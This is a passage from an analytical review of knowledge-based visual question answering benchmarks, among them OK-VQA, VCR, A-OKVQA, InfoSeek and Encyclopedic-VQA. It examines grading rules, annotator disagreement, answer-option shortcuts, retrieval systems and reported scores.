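It is also the first score in this series to exceed 70.8%. If that proportion holds for the test set and the score follows the usual grading rule, at least 8.5 points must have come from questions that the adults would have had to look up. Common sense alone could, in principle, have produced PaLI-X's 66.1%.

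Scores from different years are not always comparable, because papers use the dataset in different ways. The reference answers have two official versions, as *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* (2021) explains. The first reduced words to stems so crudely that "pony tail" became "poni tail", and the second fixed this. Saha and colleagues reported 39.4% in October 2026, the same score as MAVEx in 2021, but they kept only questions whose answer was among the 500 most common and required an exact match with a single reference. Their result therefore can't show whether the field has progressed since MAVEx.

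It is less clear whether leading laboratories still report OK-VQA. Google's scores for PaLI-X and PaLM-E date from 2023. The 2025 and 2026 results above come from work on retrieval methods, and the ReAuSE paper still used PaLM-E as a comparison in February 2025. This may mean that the laboratories have published few newer scores, but one comparison table is weak evidence. The OK-VQA website now also directs visitors to a successor dataset, A-OKVQA.

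### Knowledge or agreement?

A model that scores 66% may have the knowledge to answer more than two-thirds of the questions, because the five workers often disagreed with each other and the grading rule can take off points when they did.

OK-VQA counts each worker's answer twice to fit a scoring rule designed for ten people. An answer therefore scores 0.6 if one worker gave it and 1 if two did. Asked when the motorcycle was invented, two workers wrote 1885 and the other three wrote "30's", 1845 and 1915. GPT-3 answered 1885 and scored 1. An answer of 1915 would have scored 0.6, despite being 30 years off.

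*Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (2023) calculates how well the OK-VQA workers would do on their own test. For each question, it removes one answer and scores it against the rest. A randomly chosen answer scores 54.98% on average, the most common answer 80.94% and the least common 16.37%. These figures come from existing answers, not a new test of people, but they show how little the workers agree. On VQA v2, people score 83.3%.

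If people's scores also fall by about 28 points between the standard dataset and OK-VQA, much of the networks' original 46-point drop may reflect questions with several reasonable answers. A shortage of stored facts in neural networks cannot explain why people agree less. The comparison is rough, though, because the two human scores come from different procedures.

A model could score well above 80.94%, so the score of 79.3% is not close to the ceiling. Models face an easier test than the workers do in this calculation, because nobody removes a matching answer before scoring a model. Marino and colleagues threw out questions on which no workers agreed, so nearly every remaining question should have an answer that at least two workers gave. A model that always chose that answer would score close to 100%.

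To get there, a model would need to know the answer and predict which wording most workers preferred. All the systems in the table since 2023 score above the average worker. Some of that lead may come from knowledge, since workers who have to guess a date rarely guess the same one, and some probably comes from skill at giving the most typical answer.

Literal matching also lowers scores. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had five people judge each of about 22,100 answers that models gave to questions from OK-VQA and two other datasets. In 16.33% of cases, the standard rule gave less than half marks to an answer that at least four of the five people accepted. The opposite error, high marks for an answer that people rejected, occurred in only 1.72%. In a sample of 400 wrongly penalised answers, the most common causes were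 questions with several valid answers, answers with more or less detail than the references, and synonyms. A difference in spacing can also cause a mismatch, as in one of Saha and colleagues' examples, where the reference is "hot dog" and the model's answer is "hotdog".

If the same rate applied to PaLI-X on OK-VQA, about half of the 34 points it missed could be correct answers that the rule rejected. This is probably an overestimate for any model trained on the dataset, because the model learns the expected wording during training. The ranking of models seems more reliable than their scores. When Mañas and colleagues graded four models' OK-VQA answers with a language model instead of the standard rule, the order stayed the same, but the gaps between their scores changed.

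Some of the questions and reference answers are also faulty. In *Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering Version 2*, Reichman, Sundar and colleagues found that 41.4% of the dataset needed correcting and another 10.6% needed removing. When they retrained several systems on the corrected version, KAT, which combines GPT-3 with Wikidata, extended its relative lead. The faulty answers may have hidden part of the benefit of KAT's knowledge sources, or KAT may simply have learned more than the other systems from cleaner training data.

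## VCR and A-OKVQA: testing common sense about a scene

OK-VQA turned out to test mostly common sense, which two other datasets were designed to test. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the larger one, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), which has about 290,000 questions on 110,000 stills from films.

One still in VCR shows people at a table in a diner and a server with their food. A customer is looking at the server and pointing at another customer, and the question is why. The answer is that the customer is showing the server who ordered the pancakes. Answering requires common sense but not recognizing particular people, because the questions use labels such as "person1" and "person4" and the model receives an outline of each person in the image.

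Online workers wrote each VCR question along with an answer and a rationale, a sentence or so explaining why the answer is right. Based on keywords, 38% of the questions ask why or how, 24% concern what people are doing, and 13% ask what happened before or will happen next. A model first picks one of four answers. It then receives the correct answer and picks one of four rationales. The main score counts a question only if both choices are right, so random guessing gets 6.25%.

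### Where the wrong options come from

People who write wrong answers tend to leave traces, such as a different length or style, that a model can learn to spot. In VCR, every wrong option is therefore a correct answer to some other question. For each question, a program looks for borrowed answers with a high value of

W = log P_rel + λ · log(1 − P_sim)

Here P_rel is one language model's estimate of the probability that the borrowed answer fits the question. P_sim is another model's estimate of the probability that this answer means the same as the correct one, which would make it accidentally right. A smaller λ puts more weight on fit and makes the wrong options more tempting to both people and machines. Zellers and colleagues chose values at which people still got about 90% right.

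Each answer appears once as the correct option and three times as a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by favoring particular answers. BERT, a language model given only the four options, scored 27.7% on answers, close to chance. The table also includes later entries from the leaderboard on the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* website.

| System | Answer | Rationale | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, options only (2018) | 27.7% | 26.2% | 7.3% |
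| BERT, question and options, no image (2018) | 53.9% | 64.5% | 35.0% |
| MLB, a standard VQA network (2018) | 46.2% | 36.8% | 17.2% |
| R2C, Zellers and colleagues' own network (2018) | 65.1% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
| R2R, no image (2019) | 58.4% | 69.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT4RoI (2023) | 89.4% | 91.0% | 81.6% |
| OV-Grounding (2024) | 91.4% | 92.8% | 85.0% |
| People | 91.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

BERT did much better when it was also given the question, still without the image. When Zellers and colleagues removed the image features from R2C, its score fell by 10.7 points on answers but only 4.0 on rationales. R2R chose rationales better without the image than R2C did with it. Some of this success without the image is legitimate, because knowing which reason would support a given answer is itself a kind of common sense. But it makes the rationale score weak evidence of whether a model has used the image.

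*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, describes VCR as one of the first to put "showing your work" into practice. The results in the table cast doubt on this. If models had to understand the scene to choose the right rationale, they should mostly get both steps right or both wrong, and the combined score would be well above the product of the two separate scores. For R2C, the product is 0.651 × 0.673, or 43.8%, and the combined score is 44.0%. The two figures are almost as close for the other systems. A model that gets the answer right seems hardly any more likely to pick the right rationale, perhaps because every model is given the correct answer before the second step, even if it answered wrongly in the first.

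### Shortcuts in the options

Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found a more specific weakness: the correct option shares the most person labels with the question in 67.8% of the answer questions and 65.2% of the rationale questions. For example, one question is what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The correct answer, that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, repeats both labels and the word "dress", and none of the wrong options repeats all three.

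People naturally repeat the words of a question when they answer it in full. The borrowed options come from other films, so a program replaced their person labels, partly at random. The new labels match those in the question less often.

To see how much models relied on this, Ye and Kovashka edited the answer options. They replaced the labels in the correct option with pronouns, and replaced the pronouns and labels in the wrong options with the person named in the question. On roughly 16,000 questions about a single person, the answer accuracy of four models fell by 3.7 to 6.6 points. R2C's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 58.5%.

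Some of that loss may come from the edited options' unfamiliar style, which is rare in ordinary VCR training data. Even if the shortcut caused all of it, the models still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. Label matching therefore inflates VCR scores by several points but doesn't account for most of a model's score.

A second experiment produced larger drops. It masked one word in each option, chosen to hurt one of the models most, and the four models' accuracy on answers fell by 14 to 32 points. The masked words were often pronouns or person labels rather than words that carry the meaning, but they also included "not" and "yes", and hiding those changes an answer's meaning. Ye and Kovashka treat this experiment mainly as a guide to which words the models use.

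### Human-level scores and untrained models

OV-Grounding matched the human score in July 2024, and the leaderboard has no later entry. The human score comes from 200 questions, so it has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. Each human answer is also the majority vote of five people, so one person working alone would probably score lower.

The best systems also learned from VCR's training set of about 213,000 questions. *GPT4RoI* (2023) describes this as a way to fit the model to the answer format. *Draw-and-Understand* (2024) reports a combined score of 80.65% after the same kind of training. Besides the format, such training could teach a model the habits of VCR's writers, including the repeated labels.

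*MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) tested newer VLMs that had no such training and withheld the correct answer, so the models had to choose a rationale from the question alone. Qwen3-VL scored 65.3% with eight billion parameters and 72.1% with 32 billion, and InternVL3-38B scored 73.8%. These scores are well below the leaderboard's rationale scores, but the lack of training may not be the only cause, because withholding the answer also makes the task harder.

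The same experiment gives some evidence on whether the models lacked common-sense facts. Kim and colleagues added everyday statements from a large collection to the prompt. Statements retrieved from the text-only collection changed the three scores by −2.6 to +0.3 points, and statements from a version with matching pictures raised them by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The models may already have had the facts they needed, or the retrieval may have picked unhelpful statements. People who rated a small sample found the picture-matched statements fairly relevant, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

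A human-level score on VCR does not mean that a model understands people in films as well as humans do. On the social questions in *CineMME* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark about film clips, GPT-5 scored 63.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.0%. Both are older models, and following a clip is a different task from interpreting a single still.

### A-OKVQA's rules and four kinds of knowledge

VCR is almost entirely about people. A-OKVQA, the successor to OK-VQA, also covers common sense about objects and places, along with some facts. In *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) criticise OK-VQA for leaning towards "simple lookup knowledge". The criticism is surprising because few OK-VQA questions need a lookup, but it fits the new dataset's aim of requiring more reasoning.

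The 437 online writers had to write questions that required looking at the image, required common sense or specialised knowledge, took some thought beyond recognising an object, and did not resemble earlier questions. To help them avoid repetition, the writing tool displayed the five most similar questions already in the collection.

The researchers then ran an existing VQA network on each question and discarded those it answered correctly. Three other workers checked the rest, and a question stayed in the dataset only if most of them agreed that it met the rules. This process removed 37,687 questions, or about 60%. Most of the rejected questions asked for a colour, a count or the name of a common object, or didn't need the picture. The remaining 24,903 questions each have four answer options for multiple choice, ten free-form answers for direct answering, and three rationales.

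Annotators labelled 1,000 of the test questions by which of four kinds of knowledge they required, whereas KB-VQA's labels had ranked questions by level of knowledge. The table gives Schwenk and colleagues' example of each kind, with the direct-answer scores of three models. ViLBERT is the pretrained network from the OK-VQA comparisons, KRISP adds knowledge graphs such as ConceptNet, and GPV-2 was trained on several visual tasks and on web images of 10,000 concepts.

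| Knowledge | Example | ViLBERT | KRISP | GPV-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | A cart making many doughnuts is selling them | 24.30% | 26.63% | 39.76% |
| Visual | People associate muted colours with the 1950s | 26.55% | 26.09% | 41.19% |
| Knowledge base | Hot dogs come from Austria | 19.96% | 20.72% | 25.24% |
| Physical | Shaded places are cooler | 29.76% | 39.29% | 44.05% |

"Common sense" here means knowledge of how people behave. The usual meaning is broader and includes other things adults know without looking them up, such as that shade is cool. The question about the origin of the hot dog is knowledge-based, while the one about the 1950s colours could be classed as either knowledge-based or common-sense. Schwenk and colleagues acknowledge that common-sense and visual knowledge sometimes can't be told apart and that a question may belong to either type. Most of the questions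 fall into these two types, so the small differences between the scores for each type mean little.

### Does GPV-2's gap show missing knowledge?

GPV-2 scored 14.5 points lower on knowledge-base questions than on common-sense ones. KRISP's gap was smaller, at 5.9 points, because it did much worse than GPV-2 on common-sense questions. It also did worse on knowledge-base questions, so the smaller gap doesn't show that its knowledge graphs supplied facts that GPV-2 lacked. ViLBERT, which has no knowledge graph, had a gap of 4.3 points.

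The knowledge-base scores of all six models that Schwenk and colleagues compared are multiples of 1/531, and the physical-knowledge scores are multiples of 1/84, as we would expect if there were 177 and 28 questions, each scored in thirds of a point. If so, KRISP's lead over ViLBERT on knowledge-base questions amounts to little more than one question, and its impressive lead on physical knowledge to fewer than three.

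GPV-2's gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but it could have a cause other than missing facts. Models do much better when the correct answer is common in the training set. GPV-2 scored 44.69% when the answer appeared more than 200 times and 10.16% when it appeared one to five times. If knowledge-base questions tend to have rarer answers, such as the names of countries, a model would do worse on them simply because those answers appeared less often in training.

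The published results don't break scores down by knowledge type and answer frequency together, but comparing GPV-2 with ViLBERT partly tests whether rare answers explain the gap between knowledge types. ViLBERT is at least as sensitive to answer frequency as GPV-2, and its score falls from 35.91% on the most common answers to zero on the rarest. If rare answers fully explained the gap, ViLBERT's should be about as large as GPV-2's, but it is less than a third as large.

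GPV-2's lead over ViLBERT supports the same conclusion. It is 5.3 points on knowledge-base questions and between 14 and 16 on the other three types. The mix of common and rare answers shouldn't produce a lead as small as 5.3, because the lead is between 8.8 and 20.1 points at every level of answer frequency. With 177 questions, the difference between 5.3 and 8.8 could be due to chance. Still, the most likely explanation is that GPV-2's broader visual training helped with everything except encyclopedic facts. The stronger baseline on KB-VQA showed the same pattern.

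Missing knowledge probably explains part of GPV-2's gap, and rare answers may explain another part. Models also differ greatly in which questions they get wrong. GPV-2 missed 29.2% of the questions that the weakest of the six models, a version of GPT-3 given machine-written rationales, answered correctly. For 69% of the test questions, at least one of the six models could give the correct answer.

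### Options and rationales that give the answer away

GPV-2 scored 40.7% on the whole test set with free-form answers, and 53.7% when given four options. CLIP scored 53.94% on the four-option version without receiving the question. It compared the image with each option and chose the closest match. Random choice gives about 25%.

An example in the supplement to *A-OKVQA* shows how this can work. The question asks which vehicle is common on the pictured street, and the options are motorcycle, van, semi and bicycle. The street is full of motorcycles, so a program that matches pictures to words can answer without the question or any knowledge. Adding the question to CLIP's input lowered its score to 45.72%, probably because the researchers simply added the question's vector to the image's, which made the match less precise.

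CLIP's result means that a multiple-choice score of 54% on this dataset is no evidence of common sense, although it doesn't prove that GPV-2 was also matching pictures to words. When CLIP chose from a list of about 10,000 answers, again without the question, it scored 2.29%, so the direct-answer scores are safer to interpret.

Schwenk and colleagues also ran a version of the oracle-evidence test by giving GPV-2 a human-written rationale with each question. Rationales often contain the answer, so they repeated the test with the answer word masked.

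| What GPV-2 received | Direct answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 40.7% | 53.7% |
| Also a rationale, answer word masked | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Also the full rationale | 51.7% | 67.2% |

The full rationale added 11 points to GPV-2's direct-answer score, and the masked one added 3.2, so masking the answer word removed about 70% of the gain. Some of the lost gain may have come from copying the answer, but masking can also remove the knowledge that the test is supposed to supply. For a question about where hot dogs come from, "Austria" is both the answer and the missing fact. The knowledge itself probably added between 3.2 and 11 points.

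Rationales can describe the picture as well as supply knowledge. The one for the street scene, for example, says that a large group of people on motorcycles has gathered in the road. A model that improves after reading it may have needed help recognizing what the picture shows. Even with the full rationale, GPV-2 missed almost half of the marks for direct answers, so it also had trouble using what it read or phrasing its answers as the ten people had.

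### Pictures that contradict common sense

Most photographs show what a person would expect to see. If a model outputs that a wolf is howling at the moon, it may have detected the moon in the picture or may just be relying on the common association between wolves and the moon. *Chimera* (2025) uses the term "knowledge-recall shortcut" for answering from stored facts or common sense without interpreting the picture. A high score on VCR or A-OKVQA can't rule out this shortcut.

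*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates common sense from visual evidence by using pictures in which the two conflict. Its dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, starts from 500 images of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For each image, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence ("The wolf is howling at the") and two lists of endings, one that fits common sense ("moon", "night") and one that fits the picture ("sun", "daylight").

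The researchers first gave two VLMs the sentence alone. LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma3 gave it nearly 100%, so both had the relevant common sense. When the picture was added, the probability of "moon" fell to 17% for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.02% for Gemma3, and "sun" became the most likely word, at 26% and 44% respectively.

The same shift occurred across the dataset, where both models usually preferred the word that matched the picture. Ortu and colleagues first removed sentences for which a model already preferred the odd ending without a picture, leaving 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3. With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT still preferred the common-sense word in 27% of its examples. For Gemma3, the paper gives 24% in one place and 18% in another.

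The method biases the result slightly towards the picture. For each example, Ortu and colleagues compared the picture-based word the model rated most likely after it was given the image with the common-sense word it had rated most likely before. The remaining quarter or so is also ambiguous. A model that still answers "moon" may not be using the picture, or may have misidentified the sun as a moon. Asking it to name the object in the sky would help distinguish the two.

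Ortu and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that settle the conflict, focusing on attention heads, small components that control how much the model draws on each earlier word or visual token when it chooses the next word. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured the picture-based word directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head. The researchers then weakened these heads' attention to the image and strengthened attention to text in the 20 heads that favoured common sense. This raised the share of cases in which LLaVA-NeXT preferred the common-sense word from 27% to 74%. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

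The models therefore still had the common-sense answer available when they gave the other one, and a fairly small adjustment determined which answer they gave. A model can thus answer a question about a picture incorrectly even when it has the right fact or has seen the right thing.

Visual CounterFact, a dataset by Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to simple attributes such as an object's colour. They also found that adjusting a model's internal activity could push it towards the picture or towards its stored knowledge. Both projects use blatant contradictions, and Ortu and colleagues tested only single-word endings. Ortu and colleagues also checked the picture-favouring heads on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about ordinary images. Accuracy did not change when they suppressed the heads' attention to the image, but it fell to chance when they removed the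 image, so the models must use other components for ordinary scenes.

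## InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA: facts that people have to look up

InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, both from 2023, consist almost entirely of knowledge-based questions, while none of the datasets discussed so far consists mainly of them. Questions in the two new datasets are about particular entities, such as a specific bridge or plant species. Chen and colleagues estimate that 95.6% of InfoSeek's questions require knowledge, whereas adults judged that they could answer most OK-VQA questions without a search engine.

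InfoSeek has two parts. For the smaller one, 30 trained annotators wrote questions about things they were curious to know. Each annotator saw pictures of an entity, a description of about 15 words and the section titles of its Wikipedia article, but not the answers. They could not ask yes/no questions, ask about colour or shape, or mention the entity's name. Other annotators then looked for a short answer in the article, and questions without one were dropped. This left 8,931 questions about 806 entities. Experts checked 200 of the answers and found 95% correct.

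The larger part has 1.35 million questions that a program generated from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples, like DBpedia. Annotators wrote one or two question templates for each of 300 relations, so a triple linking a bridge to its designer becomes "Who designed this bridge?" The program discarded questions whose answer did not appear in the entity's Wikipedia article, and thinned out the most common types of question and answer. As a result, answering each question with the most frequent training answer for its wording scores only 3.2%.

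Memorising the training set doesn't help with the test. Some test questions are about entities that never appear in training, and the rest are about entities that do appear but facts that the training questions don't cover. A model can still learn from training what sort of answer each question needs and which answers are common. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on these two groups, which is slightly lower than their average if the two differ.

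### One model on four sets of questions

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several VLMs (trained them a little further) on the generated questions. The table compares the results with the same models' scores on older datasets. PaLI-17B is a smaller relative of PaLI-X, and BLIP2 connects an image encoder to an existing language model. The first row shows results for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, which received only the questions.

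| Model | VQA v2 | OK-VQA | InfoSeek, generated | InfoSeek, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, no image | 43.0% | 23.8% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| BLIP2 | 82.3% | 54.7% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| PaLI-17B | 84.6% | 64.8% | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| PaLI-X | 86.1% | 66.1% | 22.1% | 10.8% |

PaLI-X scored 44 points lower on the generated InfoSeek questions than on OK-VQA. InfoSeek requires a model to recognise the entity and know rarer facts about it, and the drop reflects both requirements as well as several other differences between the benchmarks.

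One factor is how easily the answer can be guessed from the question's wording. PaLM's score without the image was about 20 points lower on the generated questions than on OK-VQA, so perhaps that much of PaLI-X's drop comes from answers being harder to guess. The comparison is rough, because PaLM and PaLI-X would not make the same guesses. Between the older datasets, by contrast, the two drops were nearly equal, with PaLI-X scoring 20 points lower on OK-VQA than on VQA v2 and PaLM without the image scoring 19 points lower.

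The grading rules also differ, though it is hard to say which is stricter. OK-VQA gives partial credit, while InfoSeek marks an answer right or wrong but accepts some variation in names, dates and numbers. Answers average 1.3 words in OK-VQA, compared with 1.5 for InfoSeek's generated answers and 2.3 for its human-written ones. Longer answers leave more room for a mismatch in wording.

Training also helps less on InfoSeek than on OK-VQA. Almost half of OK-VQA's test answers appear in its training set, while InfoSeek's splits keep the tested facts out of training. InfoSeek's pictures come from nine collections made for recognising things such as landmarks, animals and aircraft, rather than from COCO's everyday scenes. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the PaLI models on images of only 224 by 224 pixels, which may have removed details that distinguish one entity from another.

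PaLI-X did worse still on the human-written questions, even though both parts of InfoSeek require lookups. One reason is that 53% of the human-written questions ask for a date or a number, compared with 26% of the generated validation questions. On validation questions about entities from the training set, PaLI-X scored 30.0% when the answer was a name or other words, 16.1% when it was a number and 7.7% when it was a date. Reweighting these scores to match the human-written mix lowers its accuracy from 25.8% to about 20%. Its actual score on human-written questions about entities from the training set was 12.9%, so the mix of answer types explains a little under half of the drop.

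The rest could have several causes. PaLI-X was trained on templated questions but not on human-written ones. The human-written questions also have fewer accepted answers, an average of 2.4 compared with 4.5 for the templated ones, and may require more obscure facts.

### Knowledge that a low score can hide

Before fine-tuning, both PaLI models scored close to zero on InfoSeek. Since the training questions did not contain the tested facts, Chen and colleagues argue that the models had already learned these facts and that fine-tuning helped them use them. If so, a score near zero is a poor measure of what a model has stored.

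In one of their examples, BLIP2 named the right country for two of 11 pictures of Amberd, a fortress in Armenia, before fine-tuning and for ten of 11 afterwards. Amberd was not in the training set, but other places in Armenia were. The model may have recalled where Amberd is, or it may have learned that buildings of this style tend to be in Armenia.

Dates are harder to infer from a building's style. PaLI-X got 7.7% of them right to within a year, while always choosing the most common answer got none. This suggests that fine-tuning brought out some stored facts, though not many dates. Chen and colleagues also took 30 new photographs of entities outside the training set, so that no model could have seen the pictures before. PaLI-X correctly answered 35 of 90 questions about them. That is a higher rate than on InfoSeek, but the researchers chose the subjects, which may have been easier.

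A model can also lose points by giving vague answers. InstructBLIP is a version of BLIP2 with extra training on 26 datasets, including VQA v2 and OK-VQA. Without fine-tuning on InfoSeek, it scored 7.4% on the generated questions, compared with 11.3% for BLIP2. When asked which body of water a mountain was next to, BLIP2 correctly answered "lake como", while InstructBLIP answered "lake". Chen and colleagues suspect that InstructBLIP learned to answer this way from datasets in which a general word is usually enough. After fine-tuning on InfoSeek, the two models scored almost the same (13.9% for BLIP2 and 13.7% for InstructBLIP), which supports this explanation.

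However, a vague answer doesn't always mean that the model could have given the correct specific one. When asked who designed a bridge, InstructBLIP answered "architect" and BLIP2 answered "john nash". The designer was Thomas Telford, and InstructBLIP may have been unable to name him too.

Tests without images show similar effects. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that lost credit for saying that an arch was made of "marble" because the reference answer was "Tuckahoe marble". In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had 98.2% of the tested facts stored in some form but could produce only 74.3% of them directly. Letting it reason before answering raised this to 88.7%.

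### Supplying the name, the article or the passage

The PaLI models answered from their weights. Chen and colleagues also tested a retrieval system in which CLIP picks five Wikipedia entries and a second program reads the articles. CLIP's first choice was the correct entity for only 22.2% of questions, and the system scored 19.3% on the generated questions and 18.2% on the human-written ones. When the researchers gave it the correct entity, its scores rose to 52.0% and 45.6%.

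In this test, recognition was probably the main difficulty for a system that can look things up. The result is often taken to mean that recognition is the main difficulty in InfoSeek generally, but the correct name also led the system to the correct article, so the test can't show how well a model would do with only the name and its own memory.

Encyclopedic-VQA lets researchers separate the two. *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues) matches 221,000 question-answer pairs with pictures of 16,700 species and landmarks. Some questions come from templates such as "Who founded this monastery?", which annotators answered from Wikipedia. A program generated most of the others from articles, and people checked them. A language model then replaced the entity's name with a general term, so that "Where is the Église Saint-Cannat located?" became "Where is this church located?"

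Encyclopedic-VQA includes two million Wikipedia articles and records which section contains each answer, so Mensink and colleagues could give models progressively more help. They tested PaLI-17B with the image, and PaLM and GPT-3 with text only. They graded the answers with BEM, a model trained to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. The scores below are for single-hop questions, which need only one article.

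| Extra information | PaLI-17B | PaLM | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct name | 16.7% | 31.0% | 26.9% |
| Correct article | 29.7% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| Correct section | 48.8% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| Section found with Google Lens | 28.1% | 48.8% | 44.6% |

Giving PaLM the name raised its score by 11 points, and giving it the article added another 47. PaLM therefore usually could not recall the fact even when told what the picture showed. Recognition alone would not have been enough for a model like PaLM, though it is essential for finding the right article. Providing the correct section added nine more points, because PaLM no longer had to search a whole article. The remaining 13% of answers were wrong even with the right passage, so they must reflect errors in reading, grading or the questions themselves.

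PaLI-17B missed about half of the questions even when given the correct section. It had also scored lower with the image than PaLM did without the image. Mensink and colleagues conclude that a strong language model matters for extracting an answer from text. Their PaLI had been fine-tuned on OK-VQA, so it may also have learned to prefer general answers, as InstructBLIP apparently did.

The last row shows the score of a working prototype, which sends the picture to Google Lens, an image search service, and looks up the article for the entity that Lens returns. PaLM then checks each section of the article for an answer. The prototype scored 48.8%, well above the 19.7% PaLM scored on its own but 38 points below PaLM's score with perfect retrieval.

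### Putting numbers into the formula

The InfoSeek scores make it possible to estimate how often the retrieval system answered correctly without recognising the entity. In the formula A = r·k + (1 − r)·g, the share of entities recognised is r = 0.222 and the accuracy on the generated questions is A = 0.193. The oracle test gives an estimate of k, the accuracy once the entity is known, of 0.52. Then

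g = (A − r·k) / (1 − r) = (0.193 − 0.222 × 0.52) / 0.778 ≈ 0.10

So the system correctly answered about 10% of the questions where CLIP's first choice was wrong. Those answers contributed about eight of its 19.3 points.

They may not have been guesses, because the reader saw the first 20 passages about each of five candidates and so may have had the right article even when CLIP ranked another entity first. This could explain the whole score. If the reader answered 52% of questions correctly when the right article was among the five, and none otherwise, CLIP would have needed to include that article for only 37% of questions (0.193 / 0.52).

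The calculation also assumes that the reader does as well on the entities CLIP recognises as on all entities in the oracle test. Recognised entities may be more famous and have longer articles, and the four wrong candidates may make the reader less accurate. These differences have little effect on *g* because *r* is small. As *k* rises from 0.45 to 0.60, *g* falls from 0.12 to 0.08.

For Encyclopedic-VQA, there is no need to estimate, because Mensink and colleagues report all three quantities for PaLM with Google Lens. The system found the correct section for 45.6% of questions. It answered 82.3% of those correctly, and 20.7% of the rest:

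0.456 × 0.823 + 0.544 × 0.207 = 0.488

Here *r* is the share of questions with the right section, which is a slightly stricter test than recognising the entity. The value of *g* is close to the 19.7% that PaLM scored with no picture or article, so a wrong section seems to have made little difference on average.

These figures also let us test the method used for InfoSeek. If we estimated *k* from the oracle score of 87.0% alone, we would calculate a *g* of 17% instead of 20.7%. An error of a few points is therefore plausible for InfoSeek too.

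With these values of *k* and *g*, raising *r* by ten points would add about four points to the InfoSeek system's score and six to the Encyclopedic-VQA system's.

### Why rare entities favoured the model without retrieval

Chen and colleagues grouped InfoSeek's entities by how many people viewed their Wikipedia pages each month. PaLI-17B, which answers without retrieval, beat both retrieval systems by a wide margin on the least viewed entities, especially on questions about geography, but the retrieval systems were well ahead on popular entities. This is surprising because a model without retrieval has probably read little about obscure entities, so we might expect it to do worst on them.

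A model can often answer geography questions without recognizing the building, because it can work out the continent from the architecture, vegetation or landscape. The retrieval systems give the reader model only the names or articles of the entities that CLIP suggests. If CLIP confuses an obscure church with one in another country, the reader model can't use the picture to correct the mistake. In terms of the formula, PaLI-17B probably had a much higher *g* on these questions, while the retrieval systems needed a high *r*.

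The scores by answer type fit this explanation, since a model may be able to guess a country from a photograph but can rarely guess the year a bridge opened. On generated validation questions about entities from the training set, PaLI-17B scored 27.4% when the answer was a name or other words, compared with 23.9% for the system that reads articles. The article-reading system did better on dates, at 12.3% against 3.8%, and on numbers, at 23.4% against 18.4%.

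More fine-tuning may also have helped PaLI-17B. It was fine-tuned on about 1.3 million examples, counting repeats, compared with about 13,000 for the article reader. This gave it far more chance to learn which countries go with which kinds of picture, so its success on rarely viewed entities is weak evidence that it had stored facts about them.

This also affects the comparison of retrieval with parametric knowledge. PaLI-X beat the article reader on the generated questions, 22.1% to 19.3%, but lost on the human-written ones, 10.8% to 18.2%. The generated questions contain fewer dates and numbers, so a model can score higher on them by inferring answers from the picture.

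### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly report scores on InfoSeek's validation set because the test set's answers are not public, as *UniHEAR* (2026) explains. PaLI-X scored 24.0% on the validation questions, and the 2023 oracle system scored 52.5%. On Encyclopedic-VQA, later work usually reports scores on about 4,750 "single-hop" questions. Based on its size, this set appears to include 1,000 questions with several correct answers, which Mensink and colleagues scored separately. Including them lowers the Google Lens prototype's score from 48.8% to about 45.6%, which is a fairer figure to compare with recent systems.

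The leading systems find the right article in different ways. *ReAG* (2025) filters out irrelevant passages before the model answers. *ProMSA* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose at each step whether to search by image, search by text or stop and answer. MM-R2, from *Reason Before You Retrieve* (2026), first picks a topic area of Wikipedia and then searches within it. KBMR, the retriever from *Beyond Visual Similarity*, compares images with a VLM rather than a CLIP-style program. UniHEAR matches the picture both to other pictures and to text, then reranks the combined results.

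| System | Outside source | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA, single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (2023) | None | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 18.9–25.7% | 21.1–25.3% |
| ReAG (November 2025) | Wikipedia | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| ProMSA (June 2026) | Wikipedia | 53.4% | 52.2% |
| MM-R2 (July 2026) | Wikipedia | 54.3% | 39.4% |
| OMGM with KBMR (August 2026) | Wikipedia | 50.8% | 55.0% |
| UniHEAR (August 2026) | Wikipedia | 38.6% | 56.1% |

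The ranges for Qwen3-VL-8B come from two papers whose InfoSeek scores for the model differ by almost seven points, so a lead of two or three points between systems from different papers means little. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) also found faults in the questions of both datasets.

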